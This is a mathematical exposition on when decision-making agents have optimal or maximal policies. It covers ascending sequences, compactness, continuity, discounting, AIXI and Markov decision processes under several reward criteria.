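If every ascending sequence of policies has an upper bound, then there is a best policy. To prove this, suppose there is no best policy, and first suppose the utilities have a finite supremum s. No policy has utility s, because it would be best. So we can pick a policy with utility within 1 of s, then a better one within 1/2, then a better one within 1/3, and so on. This ascending sequence has an upper bound U. The utility of U is at least as high as all of theirs, so it is at least s. No utility exceeds s, so U has utility s and is best, which is a contradiction. If the utilities have no finite supremum, we can instead pick better and better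 policies with utilities above 1, 2, 3 and so on. An upper bound would need a utility greater than every whole number, which is impossible for a real number.

This argument doesn't apply to the agent that prefers later countable ordinals, because no real-valued utility can represent its preference. If one did, there would be a gap between the utilities of α and α + 1 for every countable ordinal α. Each gap contains a fraction and the gaps don't overlap, so there would be uncountably many fractions, but the fractions are countable. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) states that a complete preference over countably many options always has a utility representation, but one over uncountably many may not.

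An incomplete preference can't have a utility in this sense, because a utility ranks every pair of policies. A weaker score is enough if it rises with every strict improvement and is equal for policies that tie. For the charity's agent, one such score is the number of people who learn to read plus the number who reach sixty, even though the agent doesn't use it to compare schools with clinics. A principle that Haïm Brezis and Felix Browder published in 1976 implies that if such a score exists and every ascending sequence has an upper bound, then every policy is either maximal or worse than some maximal policy.

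Turinici derives the principle from dependent choice. We reverse the order here so that higher scores are better. Suppose first that the scores are bounded. For each policy P, let β(P) be the supremum of the scores of the policies at least as good as P. If P is not maximal, β(P) is higher than P's score, and we can move to a better policy whose score is more than halfway from P's score to β(P). We repeat this as long as we can.

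The walk stops only at a maximal policy. If it never stops, it produces an ascending sequence, which has an upper bound U. Any policy at least as good as U is also at least as good as every policy on the walk, so β(U) is no higher than the β value of any policy on the walk. Each move covers more than half the remaining distance to a number that is at least β(U), so the scores on the walk approach a limit no lower than β(U). The score of U is at least that limit, so no policy at least as good as U has a higher score, and U is maximal.

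In *Minimal element theorems revisited*, Hamel and Zălinescu (2018) remove the assumption that the scores are bounded by replacing each score t with t/(1 + |t|). This keeps the scores in the same order and puts them all between −1 and 1.

Some preferences have no such score. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) constructs examples over mixtures of options, where the space of mixtures has uncountably many dimensions. For these preferences, checking that sequences have upper bounds may not be enough, and we may have to check longer chains.

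### Why randomising agents always have ascending sequences

The absence of ascending sequences guarantees a maximal policy, but hardly any agent that can randomise meets this condition. Suppose an expected-utility agent strictly prefers policy A to policy B and can choose between them by lot before its first step. For each n, it can follow A with probability 1 − 1/n and B with probability 1/n. If u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the two policies, the expected utility of this mixture is

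u(A) − (u(A) − u(B))/n.

The mixture gets better as n grows, so the mixtures form an ascending sequence. The sequence starts at B when n = 1, and its expected utility approaches u(A) without reaching it. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, the values are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the same as the payoffs of the delayed button. Unlike the delayed button's sequence, this one has an available upper bound, A. If the agent can choose only A, B or one of their mixtures, A is the best policy.

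An expected-utility agent that can randomise between any two of its policies has an upward well-founded preference only if it is indifferent between all of them. A finite Markov decision process with discounted rewards always has an optimal policy, but it also has infinite sequences of ever-better policies, unless every policy has the same value.

The argument also works without numerical utilities. Under the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a mixture of A and any third option to the same mixture of B and that option. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (2023) uses this axiom to place mixtures strictly between a worse and a better lottery. If A is better than B, a fair coin toss between them is better than B and worse than A. Another coin toss, between A and that mixture, lowers the chance of ending up with B from 1/2 to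 1/4. Repeating this step lowers it to 1/8 and so on, and each mixture is better than the last but still worse than A. Agents with incomplete preferences therefore have ascending sequences too, if they satisfy independence and strictly prefer one policy to another.

Without independence, A might not be an upper bound for the mixtures. The agent in an earlier example prefers a higher probability of pressing a button but ranks certainty below everything else. It prefers never pressing to certainly pressing, so by independence it should prefer never pressing to a coin toss between the two, but it prefers the coin toss. Its preferences contain an ascending sequence with no upper bound. Colaço Carr and colleagues also prove that a complete and transitive preference over probability distributions can leave an agent with no optimal policy.

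With an infinite horizon, even an agent that never randomises can easily have an ascending sequence of policies. Suppose the right action at step t earns (1/2)^t and the wrong action earns nothing. A policy that takes the right action for the first n steps and the wrong action after that earns 1 − (1/2)^n in total. These policies form an ascending sequence as n increases, and the best policy is to always take the right action, which earns 1.

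### Reverse well-ordered preferences

A preference is reverse well-ordered if every non-empty set of policies has a greatest member, so an agent with such a preference always has a best policy. Once we group tied policies, a preference is reverse well-ordered exactly when it is complete and upward well-founded, because under a complete preference any maximal member of a set is also its greatest. The agent that can't compare any two of its infinitely many causes has a preference that is upward well-founded but not reverse well-ordered.

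If a real-valued utility represents a reverse well-ordered preference, it can take only countably many values. For any value v except the lowest, the values below v have a greatest member w, so the utility takes no value between w and v. Each such gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps overlap. Since there are only countably many fractions, there are only countably many gaps and therefore countably many values.

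This condition is very restrictive. It allows only countably many values, but an agent with an infinite horizon and at least two actions has uncountably many deterministic policies, so uncountably many of them would have to tie at some single value. The condition also rules out randomising between two policies of different value, since the mixtures would take every value in between. Having only countably many values is not sufficient to meet the condition. The delayed button has countably many payoffs, but each further delay raises the payoff.

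The restriction comes from using real numbers. If we reverse the preference over countable ordinals, so that earlier ones are better, every non-empty set of policies has a greatest member, and ordinal 0 is the best policy. This preference has uncountably many levels, and no real-valued utility represents it.

### A procedure for checking an agent

For an agent with a transitive preference, the check goes as follows.

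1. Look for an ascending sequence. If we can prove that there is none, the agent has a maximal policy, which is best if the preference is complete.
2. If there is one, look for an available policy at least as good as everything in it. If no such policy exists, the agent has no best policy. It may still have a maximal one, but only if its preference is incomplete.
3. If such a policy exists, check whether anything is better than it. If so, continue the search from there.

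With a real-valued utility, we can shorten the search by choosing an ascending sequence of policies whose utilities approach the supremum. An upper bound for that sequence is a best policy, and if the sequence has no upper bound, there is no best policy. If no ascending sequence approaches the supremum, some policy attains it.

The choice of sequence matters. In the earlier example with buttons A, B and C, pressing B at step 1 is an upper bound for all the presses of A, but it is far from best. The supremum is 2, so the sequence to check is later and later presses of B. Button C, which always gives 2, is an upper bound for that sequence and is therefore best.

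A natural candidate for an upper bound is the policy that the sequence approaches. This works for policies that act rightly for longer and longer, because the policy they approach, always acting rightly, is better than all of them. But if the policies press the delayed button later and later, they approach the policy of never pressing it, which gives a reward of 0 and so isn't an upper bound.

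## Checking compactness and continuity

An ascending sequence of policies may approach a policy that is better than all of them, or one that is much worse, such as never pressing the delayed button. Two conditions together rule out the second case. The set of policies must be compact, which means roughly that every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to an available policy. The value of a policy must also not drop at the limit of a sequence. An agent that meets both conditions has a best policy, or at least a maximal one if its preference is incomplete.

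### When two policies are close

Two policies are close if they agree on every history up to some late step. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) define the distance between two deterministic policies as e^(−T), where T is the first step at which they choose different actions after some history. The distance is 0 if they never differ.

Let "press at step t" mean pressing at step t and waiting at every other step, regardless of what has happened. Pressing at step 3 and pressing at step 8 first differ at step 3, so their distance is e^(−3), about 0.05. Pressing at step 10 and pressing at step 20 are about 0.00005 apart.

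A sequence of policies converges to a policy P if, for every step k, all but finitely many of the policies agree with P up to step k. Policies that press at later and later steps therefore converge to the policy that never presses. How close two policies are depends only on the actions they take, so they can be very close and still have very different values.

### Why the set of policies is compact

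A set of policies is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The set of numbers from 0 to 1 is compact, but it isn't if we remove 1, because the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converges to 1, which is no longer in the set.

Compactness can also be defined using closed sets. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. A collection of sets has the finite intersection property if any finitely many of them have a member in common. A set of policies is compact exactly when every collection of its closed subsets with this property has a member common to all of them. The whole numbers are not compact, because any finitely many of the sets {1, 2, 3, …}, {2, 3, 4, …}, {3, 4, 5, …}, … have a number in common, but no number is in all of them.

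If an agent has finitely many actions and countably many possible histories, its set of deterministic policies is compact. To prove this, we number the histories and take any sequence of policies. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many of the policies take the same action after history 1. We keep only those. Infinitely many of these take the same action after history 2, so we again keep only those, and so on down the list.

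Let P be the policy that, after each history, takes the action shared by the policies kept at that stage. We pick one policy from those kept at stage 1, a later one from those kept at stage 2, and so on. Every policy from the nth pick onward agrees with P on the first n histories, so the subsequence converges to P.

In this proof, two policies are closer the further they agree from the start of the numbered list of histories. If there are finitely many percepts, each step has only finitely many histories, so this amounts to agreeing for more steps. Lattimore and Hutter prove compactness from the fact that there are only finitely many ways to behave up to any given step. The agent with two actions and two percepts has uncountably many policies, but about two million are enough to match any policy's behaviour over the first three steps.

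With infinitely many percepts, a sequence of policies can converge under one measure of closeness but not the other. Suppose the first percept can be any whole number, and the nth policy presses at step 2 if that number was n and otherwise never presses. Any two of these policies differ at step 2, so no subsequence converges in Lattimore and Hutter's distance. But after any particular history at most one of them presses, so they converge to never pressing when closeness is measured using the numbered list.

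If an agent can randomise, we count two policies as close when their action probabilities are close on many histories. With finitely many actions, the larger set that includes randomised policies is also compact.

### Values that do not drop at a limit

The value function is continuous if, whenever policies converge to P, their values converge to the value of P. For a best policy to exist we need only half of this, called upper semicontinuity, which allows the value to jump up at a limit but not to drop. Formally, if policies P₁, P₂, P₃, … converge to P, then

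lim sup V(Pₙ) ≤ V(P),

where the left side is the largest number that the values approach along some subsequence. Equivalently, for every number c, the set of policies with a value of at least c is closed.

Suppose pressing at step t has value 1 − 1/t and never pressing has value 5. As the press moves later, the values approach 1, but at the limit, which is never pressing, the value jumps to 5. This value function is upper semicontinuous but not continuous, and never pressing is the best policy.

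A preference without numerical values can meet a similar condition. The condition is that, for every policy x, the set U(x) of policies at least as good as x is closed. So if every policy in a convergent sequence is at least as good as x, the limit is too.

### The existence theorem

Suppose an agent's set of policies is compact and non-empty, its preference is a preorder, and every set U(x) is closed. Then the agent has a maximal policy. If its preference is also complete, the agent has a best policy.

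To prove this, we take any non-empty chain of policies and consider, for each x in the chain, the set U(x) of policies at least as good as x. Any finitely many policies in the chain include a best one, since the agent can compare them all, and that policy is in U(x) for each of them. The sets therefore have the finite intersection property. Because they are closed and the set of policies is compact, some policy belongs to all of them. Every non-empty chain therefore has an upper bound, and Zorn's lemma gives a maximal policy.

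If the preference is complete, the set of all policies is a chain, so any upper bound for it is a best policy and we don't need Zorn's lemma. The argument isn't circular, because we can check that the policy space is compact and the relevant sets are closed without knowing which policy is best.

With numerical values and finitely many actions, we can also build a best policy one history at a time. Let s be the supremum of the values. We group the policies by their action after history 1. There are finitely many groups, so at least one has supremum s, and we fix that group's action. We then divide that group by the action after history 2, and so on. There are policies arbitrarily close to the resulting policy P with values arbitrarily close to s. By upper semicontinuity, P has a value of at least s, so it is best.

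### Diagnosing the delayed button

In the delayed button problem, this construction produces the worst possible policy. Pressing at step 1 yields 0, while the policies that wait have supremum 1, so the construction selects waiting. At step 2, pressing yields 0.5 and the policies that wait still have supremum 1, so it selects waiting again. The same happens at every later step, so the resulting policy never presses the button.

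The agent has two actions, so its set of policies is compact. The problem is the value function. The policies "press at step t" converge to "never press" and their values converge to 1, but never pressing has value 0. The value drops at that one limit and is continuous everywhere else. (If policies converge to one that first presses at step 7, all but finitely many of them also first press at step 7.)

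Setting the value of never pressing to 1 would restore continuity, but it would also make never pressing the best policy. Any higher value would also make it best, and any value below 1 would leave the agent with no best policy. Pressing at a particular step is therefore never best, whatever value we give to never pressing.

We could instead forbid the agent to wait forever. The value function is continuous on the remaining policies, but they no longer form a compact set, because policies that press later and later converge to waiting forever, which we have excluded.

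The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, with the added button that always yields exactly 1, the agent has a best policy even though the value still drops at "never press".

### Incomplete and cyclic preferences

Compactness can also guarantee a best policy for some incomplete preferences. *Existence and uniqueness of maximal elements for preference relations* (Bueno, Cotrina and García, 2023) proves by induction that if a preference is transitive and any two options have a common upper bound, then any finite set of options has one too. If the set of policies is also compact and every U(x) is closed, some policy is at least as good as all the others. The charity's agent would have a best policy if it could also choose one that taught as many people to read as the schools do and helped as many reach sixty as the clinics do.

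Without transitivity, compactness and closed sets do not guarantee a maximal element. The stamp collector's preferences form a cycle, so no stamp is maximal, even though the set of stamps is finite and therefore compact, and all its subsets are closed.

If the preference has no cycles, we can replace transitivity with a different continuity condition, that the set of policies strictly worse than y is open for each policy y. Suppose no policy were maximal. Every policy would then be strictly worse than some y, so these open sets would cover the whole set of policies. If that set is compact, finitely many of them, those for y₁ to yₙ, would cover it. Each of these n policies would then be strictly worse than another of the n, which is impossible because a preference without cycles always has a maximal element in a finite set.

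Bueno and colleagues allow cycles too, and require neither completeness nor transitivity. Their theorem covers options that are points in ordinary n-dimensional space, and it requires three things:

- The set of available options is non-empty, compact and convex, so it contains every mixture of any two of its members.
- For each option x, the set of options strictly better than x and the set of options strictly worse than x are both open.
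- If two options are strictly better than x, so is every mixture of them.

A maximal option then exists. The proof finds an available option x and, if anything is better than x, a hyperplane through x. Every available option lies on the hyperplane or on one side of it, and everything better than x lies strictly on the other side. So no available option is better than x.

Suppose the stamp collector can choose a lottery over the three stamps. She prefers one lottery to another if a stamp drawn from the first is more likely to beat a stamp drawn from the second than to lose to it. The lotteries form a triangle, which is compact and convex, and her preference meets the other two conditions. Her maximal option gives each stamp a probability of 1/3, since any stamp beats a draw from this lottery with probability 1/3 and loses to it with probability 1/3.

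The theorem also applies to an agent that chooses by lottery among finitely many infinite-horizon policies. It does not cover lotteries over all the agent's policies, because these do not fit into a finite-dimensional space.

Randomising doesn't help if the preference is discontinuous. The probabilities from 0 to 1 form a compact set, but the agent that ranks pressing with certainty below everything else has a preference that drops at the limit, p = 1.

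Incompleteness also makes it risky to solve a series of simpler problems and take the limit of the solutions. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) gives an example in which a shopper, Ann, has 1 unit of money to spend on two goods. She gives a purchase of amounts q₁ and q₂ two scores, q₁ + q₂ and q₁ + 2q₂, and considers one purchase at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both.

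Good 1 costs 1 and good 2 costs 1 + 1/n. For every n, buying one unit of good 1 is maximal, because spending anything on good 2 lowers the first score. At the limiting price of 1, one unit of good 2 gives scores of 1 and 2, while one unit of good 1 gives 1 and 1. So buying good 1 is maximal in every problem in the series but not in the limiting problem, even though Ann's preference is continuous. When a preference is both complete and continuous and the options vary continuously, a limit of best options is always best.

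### How discounting restores continuity

Discounting gives later rewards less weight. With geometric discounting, a reward at step t counts g^t times its size, for some g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.9 and rewards are between 0 and 1, everything after the first 50 steps adds at most

0.9⁵¹ + 0.9⁵² + 0.9⁵³ + … = 0.9⁵¹ / 0.1 ≈ 0.05

to the value of a policy. The maximum total over all steps is 9.

Two policies that agree for the first 50 steps have the same expected rewards over those steps, so their values differ by at most 0.05. This holds in any environment, including random ones. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, state the general bound, which is that the values of policies that agree for k steps differ by at most the total weight of the later steps. (They divide both quantities by the total weight of all steps.)

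If the weights are summable (their total is finite), the total weight of the steps after step k shrinks to 0 as k grows. The value function is then continuous, so by the existence theorem there is a best policy.

In the discounted button problem, first pressing the button at step t is worth g^t(1 − 1/t). Waiting from step t to step t + 1 raises this value exactly when g > 1 − 1/t², or equivalently when t < 1/√(1 − g). The best time to press is therefore the first step at or above 1/√(1 − g). If 1/√(1 − g) is a whole number, the next step is equally good.

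| Discount g | Best step to press | Payoff before discounting | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 10 or 11 | 0.90 or 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 0.999 | 32 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 0.9999 | 100 or 101 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

As g approaches 1, the best step to press at grows without limit, and the best policies converge to never pressing. At g = 1 there is no best policy. Discounting gives the agent a definite time to press, but that time depends entirely on g. If the agent doesn't care when it gets the reward, a discount of 0.9 makes it take a reward of 0.75 when it could have had 0.99 by waiting.

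Discounting also doesn't guarantee an optimal policy if rewards can grow as fast as the weights shrink. Suppose g is 0.9 and pressing at step t pays (1/0.9)^t × (1 − 1/t), so that payoffs grow by at least 11% per step. The discounted values are again 1 − 1/t, so no policy is best. This is one reason existence theorems usually assume bounded rewards.

The weights don't have to be geometric. With power discounting, for example, a reward at step t might have weight 1/t². *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* compares such schemes by their effective horizon, the number of further steps that carry all but a small fraction of the remaining weight. If that fraction is 1%, the effective horizon for g = 0.9 is 44 steps at any age of the agent. For weights of 1/t² it is about 99t steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. Both sets of weights are summable, so both guarantee a best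 policy when rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions and percepts. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) uses an effective horizon to stop planning after finitely many steps, chosen so that later rewards can add at most ε/2 to the value.

Hyperbolic discounting, which economists use to model human impatience, gives a reward delayed by d steps a weight of 1/(1 + κd), where κ > 0. These weights have an infinite sum, so they don't guarantee continuity.

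### Undiscounted rewards that fade

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem doesn't require summable weights. It is enough that the most reward any policy can expect to collect after step t shrinks to 0 as t grows. If pressing at step t gives a reward of 1/t, this condition holds without discounting, because no policy can collect more than 1/(t + 1) after step t. It fails for the delayed button, because a policy can still collect almost 1 after any step.

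An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it stated this condition separately for each policy. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) required only that each policy's expected value after step t shrink to 0 as t grows. The undiscounted delayed button meets this requirement, since a policy that presses at step 7 gets no reward after step 7, and a policy that never presses gets no reward at all. The other assumptions also hold, so the theorem would guarantee a best policy, but none exists.

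The error is in the proof that the value function is continuous. The proof compares a policy with others that agree with it for t steps, and treats the later rewards as negligible for all of them once t is large. But the other policies can change with t. For example, the policy of never pressing agrees for t steps with the policy of pressing at step t + 1, and the second policy still has almost all its reward to come. The 2013 version corrects this by requiring the later rewards to shrink at a common rate for all policies.

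### An optimal plan that the agent keeps postponing

An agent can have an optimal plan at every step and still do as badly as possible. Suppose the agent counts only the rewards of the current step and the next, both at full weight. Its value function is continuous, so it always has an optimal plan. With the delayed button, that plan is to wait now and press at the next step. At that step, the agent looks one step further ahead and makes the same plan again, so it never presses.

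Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent sticks to its plans in every environment exactly when the weights it uses at step k, for rewards from step k onwards, are a constant multiple of the weights it used for those rewards at step 1. If the weights depend only on the delay until the reward, geometric discounting is the only kind that meets this condition. Robert Strotz proved a similar result for continuous time in 1955.

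An agent that knows its weights will shift can treat its future selves as other players in a game. Under the same assumptions as the existence theorem, Lattimore and Hutter prove that this game has an equilibrium, a policy from which no self gains by deviating alone. In their version of the button problem, the first press gives a reward of 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. The agent that looks two steps ahead has exactly two equilibria, pressing at every odd step and pressing at every even step. It gets 1/2 from the first and 2/3 from the second. Both avoid endless delay, but the agent still has to choose between them.

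### Existence results for AIXI

AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers, in effect, every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI is defined as following a policy that maximises expected discounted reward over this mixture, so the definition makes sense only if such an optimal policy exists.

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem shows that an optimal policy exists in every environment if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, its rewards are between 0 and 1, and its discount weights are summable. Leike and Hutter point out that the theorem covers AIXI's mixture of environments. The optimal policy may not be unique, since two actions can tie. No program can compute AIXI. More recent work still relies on summable weights. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for example, defines a discount sequence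 as having a finite total.

An optimal policy for AIXI's mixture may still be a bad policy in the environment AIXI faces. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a mixture that makes AIXI follow it. Most of the weight in this mixture goes to an environment that gives no more reward once the agent departs from the policy. AIXI then follows the policy as long as its expected future reward stays above a small threshold, which Leike and Hutter can set as low as they like. The expected loss of reward keeps AIXI from finding out whether departing from the policy would be better.

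Wyeth and Hutter extend the existence result to agents that don't maximise a sum of rewards. Their version of AIXI assigns a utility directly to each complete history. This utility must be continuous, meaning that for any infinite history, the lowest and highest utilities among histories that share its first n steps both approach that history's utility as n grows. The delayed button fails this test. However many times the agent has waited, it could still get 0 or almost 1, so the gap between the lowest and highest utilities stays at 1.

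With finitely many actions and percepts, the set of histories is compact, for the same reason as the set of policies. If utility is continuous, then for any ε > 0 there is an n such that any two histories that agree for the first n steps differ in utility by less than ε. Two policies that agree for n steps produce the same probabilities for those steps, so their expected utilities differ by at most ε. Expected utility is therefore continuous in the policy, and because the set of policies is compact, a best policy exists. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is an example of a continuous utility.

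### What infinite action sets break

If an agent has infinitely many actions, it may have no best policy even with discounting and only one step. Suppose it names a positive whole number n and gets a reward of 1 − 1/n. Policies that name different numbers differ at step 1, so a sequence of policies that name larger and larger numbers has no convergent subsequence. The set of policies is therefore not compact, although the value function is continuous. Lattimore and Hutter note that with infinitely many actions or observations, their results would have to use policies that are only nearly optimal.

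Having infinitely many percepts is less of a problem. With finitely many actions and countably many histories, the set of policies is still compact if we measure closeness by the numbered list. Expected discounted reward is also continuous in this sense, because for any policy and any number of steps, finitely many histories account for almost all the probability, and policies that agree on those histories have almost the same expected reward over those steps. So if rewards are bounded and weights are summable, an optimal policy exists.

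*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* suggests relaxing the assumption of finite sets, for example by using compact sets of actions and percepts. An action might then be a throttle setting anywhere from 0 to 1. Compactness is again not enough, because the payoff could rise as the throttle approaches 1 and then drop at 1, leaving no best setting.

If there are finitely many percepts, and their probabilities depend continuously on all the actions so far, discounting again guarantees a best policy. If the last step is fixed, we can work backwards from it. The expected reward at the last step is a continuous function of the throttle setting, so some setting maximises it, and the maximum varies continuously with the earlier settings. The same then holds one step earlier, and so on back to step 1. As we move the last step later, discounting ensures that the maximum values after each history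 converge at the same rate for all settings, so their limits are continuous too. So after every history, some setting achieves the highest possible value, and a policy that always picks such a setting is best.

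## Checking the reward criterion and the state space

Discounting usually gives an agent a best policy, but that policy depends on the discount factor, and many problems have no natural discount factor. Without discounting, there are several ways to compare infinite streams of rewards, and the same agent can have a best policy under one of them and none under another. The existence of a best policy also depends on whether the environment has finitely many states.

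### Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent observes the current state, takes an action and gets a reward. The process then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The delayed button is an MDP with infinitely many states.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sorts policies by the information they use. A general policy can use the whole history. A Markovian policy uses only the current state and the step number, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. With ten states and two actions, there are uncountably many deterministic policies, but only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them are stationary. A finite set of policies has a best member if the preference is complete. So an MDP has a best policy if, for every policy, some stationary deterministic policy is at least as good.

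The agent also needs a criterion for comparing streams of rewards. Five are common:

- **Discounted reward.** A reward at step t has weight g^t, as before.
- **Total reward.** All rewards count equally. The total must be well defined, which rules out streams such as 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on.
- **Average reward.** The value of a policy is the limit of its average reward per step.
- **Overtaking.** The agent compares running totals. Policy A is at least as good as policy B if, for every margin ε > 0, A's expected running total is eventually never more than ε below B's.
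- **Blackwell optimality.** A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor close enough to 1.

The average reward may not converge. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for one step, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on. Its average reward keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3. We then have to use the upper or lower limit of the averages. In a finite MDP, this choice doesn't affect whether an optimal policy exists.

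### What finite models guarantee

Suppose an agent starts untrained. At each step it can work for a reward of 1 and stay untrained, or train for a reward of 0. Once trained, it gets 2 at every step. Let g be 0.9, and count the current reward at full weight. Being trained is then worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and the value v of being untrained satisfies

v = max(1 + 0.9v, 0 + 0.9 × 20).

The solution is v = 18, and the agent should train immediately.

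In a Bellman equation with discount factor g, the value of a state is the expected reward now plus g times the expected value of the next state, for whichever available action makes this sum highest. Grand-Clément proves that with finitely many states and actions these equations have exactly one solution. If we put two guesses for the values into the right-hand side, the largest difference between the results is at most g times the largest difference between the guesses. Because g is less than 1, repeated substitution converges to the same values from any starting guess.

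A stationary policy that takes a maximising action in every state achieves these values. Using the history can't improve on it, because whatever the agent does for one step, its expected reward plus g times the expected value of the next state is at most the value of the current state. We can repeat this argument over more and more steps, and discounting shrinks the remaining value to 0.

At g = 1, substitution no longer shrinks the differences, but finite MDPs still have optimal policies under several undiscounted criteria. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) cites a theorem from Martin Puterman's textbook for total reward. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) lists the corresponding results for average reward and Blackwell optimality. David Blackwell proved the Blackwell optimality result in 1962.

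With infinitely many states, discounted problems still have optimal stationary policies if rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions. *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards* (Harrison, 1972) replaces bounded rewards with a weaker condition that limits how far the expected next reward can differ from the current one. The earlier button whose payoff grows by at least 11% per step violates this condition, because an agent that has earned nothing so far can get an arbitrarily large reward at the next step.

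| Criterion | Finitely many states and actions | Countably many states, finitely many actions |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted | best stationary deterministic policy (Grand-Clément) | best stationary policy if rewards are bounded (Harrison) |
| Total | best stationary deterministic policy if totals are well defined (Puterman) | may have none, even for reaching a target |
| Average | best stationary deterministic policy (Grand-Clément and colleagues) | may have none, as on a ladder where stopping is irrevocable |
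| Blackwell | best stationary deterministic policy (Blackwell) | may have none, as with the delayed button |
| Overtaking | may have none, as with two alternating streams | may have none |

### A ladder without a top

*On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) discusses an example from Puterman's textbook. An agent starts on the first rung of an endless ladder. Staying on rung i earns a reward of 1 − 1/i per step, climbing earns 0, and the agent's goal is to maximize its average reward.

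Suppose first that an agent that stays on a rung once must stay there forever. Its average reward is 1 − 1/i if it stops at rung i and 0 if it never stops. These are the same payoffs as in the delayed button, so no policy is best, even if the agent can randomise.

Now suppose the agent can climb again after staying, as in Puterman's version. It can stay for one step on rung 1, two steps on rung 2, three on rung 3 and so on, which gives the rewards

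0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0, …

By the time the agent leaves rung n, it has taken n(n + 3)/2 steps and earned n(n − 1)/2, so its average reward per step is (n − 1)/(n + 3). That is 0.69 after 10 rungs, 0.96 after 100 and 0.996 after 1,000. The average tends to 1, and every reward is below 1, so this policy is optimal.

No stationary deterministic policy matches it. Such a policy either climbs forever and averages 0, or stays forever on the first rung i where it chooses to stay and averages 1 − 1/i.

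A randomised stationary policy does reach 1, however. Suppose the agent climbs from rung i with probability 1/(i + 1) at each step. The expected reward for a step on rung i is

i/(i + 1) × (1 − 1/i) = (i − 1)/(i + 1).

With probability 1 the agent eventually leaves every rung, so its expected reward per step and its average reward both tend to 1. To reach this limit, the agent has to spend longer and longer on the rungs without staying on any of them forever. It can do this by counting steps or by tossing coins.

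Xia and colleagues attribute the failure of stationary deterministic policies to a lack of continuity. These policies form a compact set, but the value drops at a limit, as with the delayed button. As k grows, the policies that climb to rung k and then stay there converge to the policy of always climbing. Their average rewards converge to 1, but always climbing has an average reward of 0.

In a variant, staying on rung i costs 1/i, climbing is free, and the agent minimises its average cost. The costs of the same policies now converge to 0, the cost of always climbing. The average cost is therefore continuous, and always climbing is optimal. Xia and colleagues use the same compactness argument to find conditions under which an optimal policy exists for switching servers on and off when the queue can grow without limit.

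### Reaching a target

An agent with infinitely many states may have no best policy even if its only goal is to reach a target once. We can treat this as a total-reward problem by giving a reward of 1 for the first arrival, so that a policy's value is its probability of reaching the target.

*How to Play in Infinite MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) uses another ladder. At each rung the agent can climb or turn off towards the target, and the higher it turns off, the more likely it is to get there. For example, turning off at rung i might succeed with probability 1 − 1/2^i. The agent can make its chance of success as close to 1 as it likes, but no policy makes success certain, because the agent has to turn off somewhere to have any chance and every rung carries some risk. In a finite MDP, by contrast, a single stationary deterministic policy maximises the probability of reaching the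 target from every starting state.

Some proofs for finite MDPs rely on the fact that a finite set of positive probabilities has a smallest member. With infinitely many states, the probabilities of success from different states can all be positive and still get arbitrarily close to 0.

A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the supremum. For any ε > 0 such a policy exists whenever the supremum is finite, but it might be complicated. When the goal is to reach a target, some stationary deterministic policy is ε-optimal. Suppose each state has finitely many possible successors, and take any policy within ε/2 of the supremum. Every successful run reaches the target after finitely many steps, so for some n the policy reaches it within n steps with a probability within ε of the supremum. In n steps the agent can visit only finitely many states. If we treat leaving this finite set as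 failure, we get a finite MDP whose best stationary deterministic policy is ε-optimal in the original problem.

That policy may depend on the starting state. Donald Ornstein proved in 1969 that one stationary deterministic policy can be ε-optimal from every state at once. His construction numbers the states and proceeds in rounds. Round i takes a policy that is almost best from state i, given the choices fixed in earlier rounds, and fixes its choices in all the states where it does well. Each round can slightly reduce what the agent can achieve from other states, but the permitted losses shrink quickly enough to add up to less than ε.

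If the agent faces an opponent and both choose from finitely many actions at the same time, the agent still has ε-optimal policies that use only the current state, according to *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024). However, these policies must randomise and may depend on where the game starts. With one bit of memory, a single policy can be ε-optimal from every starting state.

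### Policies that need infinite memory

Other goals require more memory. In an example from Kiefer and colleagues' 2019 paper, an agent at home picks a whole number n. It returns home with probability 1 − 1/2^n and otherwise gets stuck elsewhere forever. Its goal is to return home infinitely often.

An agent that always picks the same number eventually gets stuck, because it runs the same risk on every trip. Any finite memory has the same problem, even with randomisation. The agent has only finitely many ways of choosing a number, each carries a positive risk, and one of these risks is the smallest. To succeed, the agent has to pick larger and larger numbers. If it picks k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and so on, its chance of ever getting stuck is at most

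1/2^(k+1) + 1/2^(k+2) + 1/2^(k+3) + … = 1/2^k.

With k = 7 this is less than 0.8%. But the first trip always carries some risk, so no policy is certain to succeed and there is no best policy.

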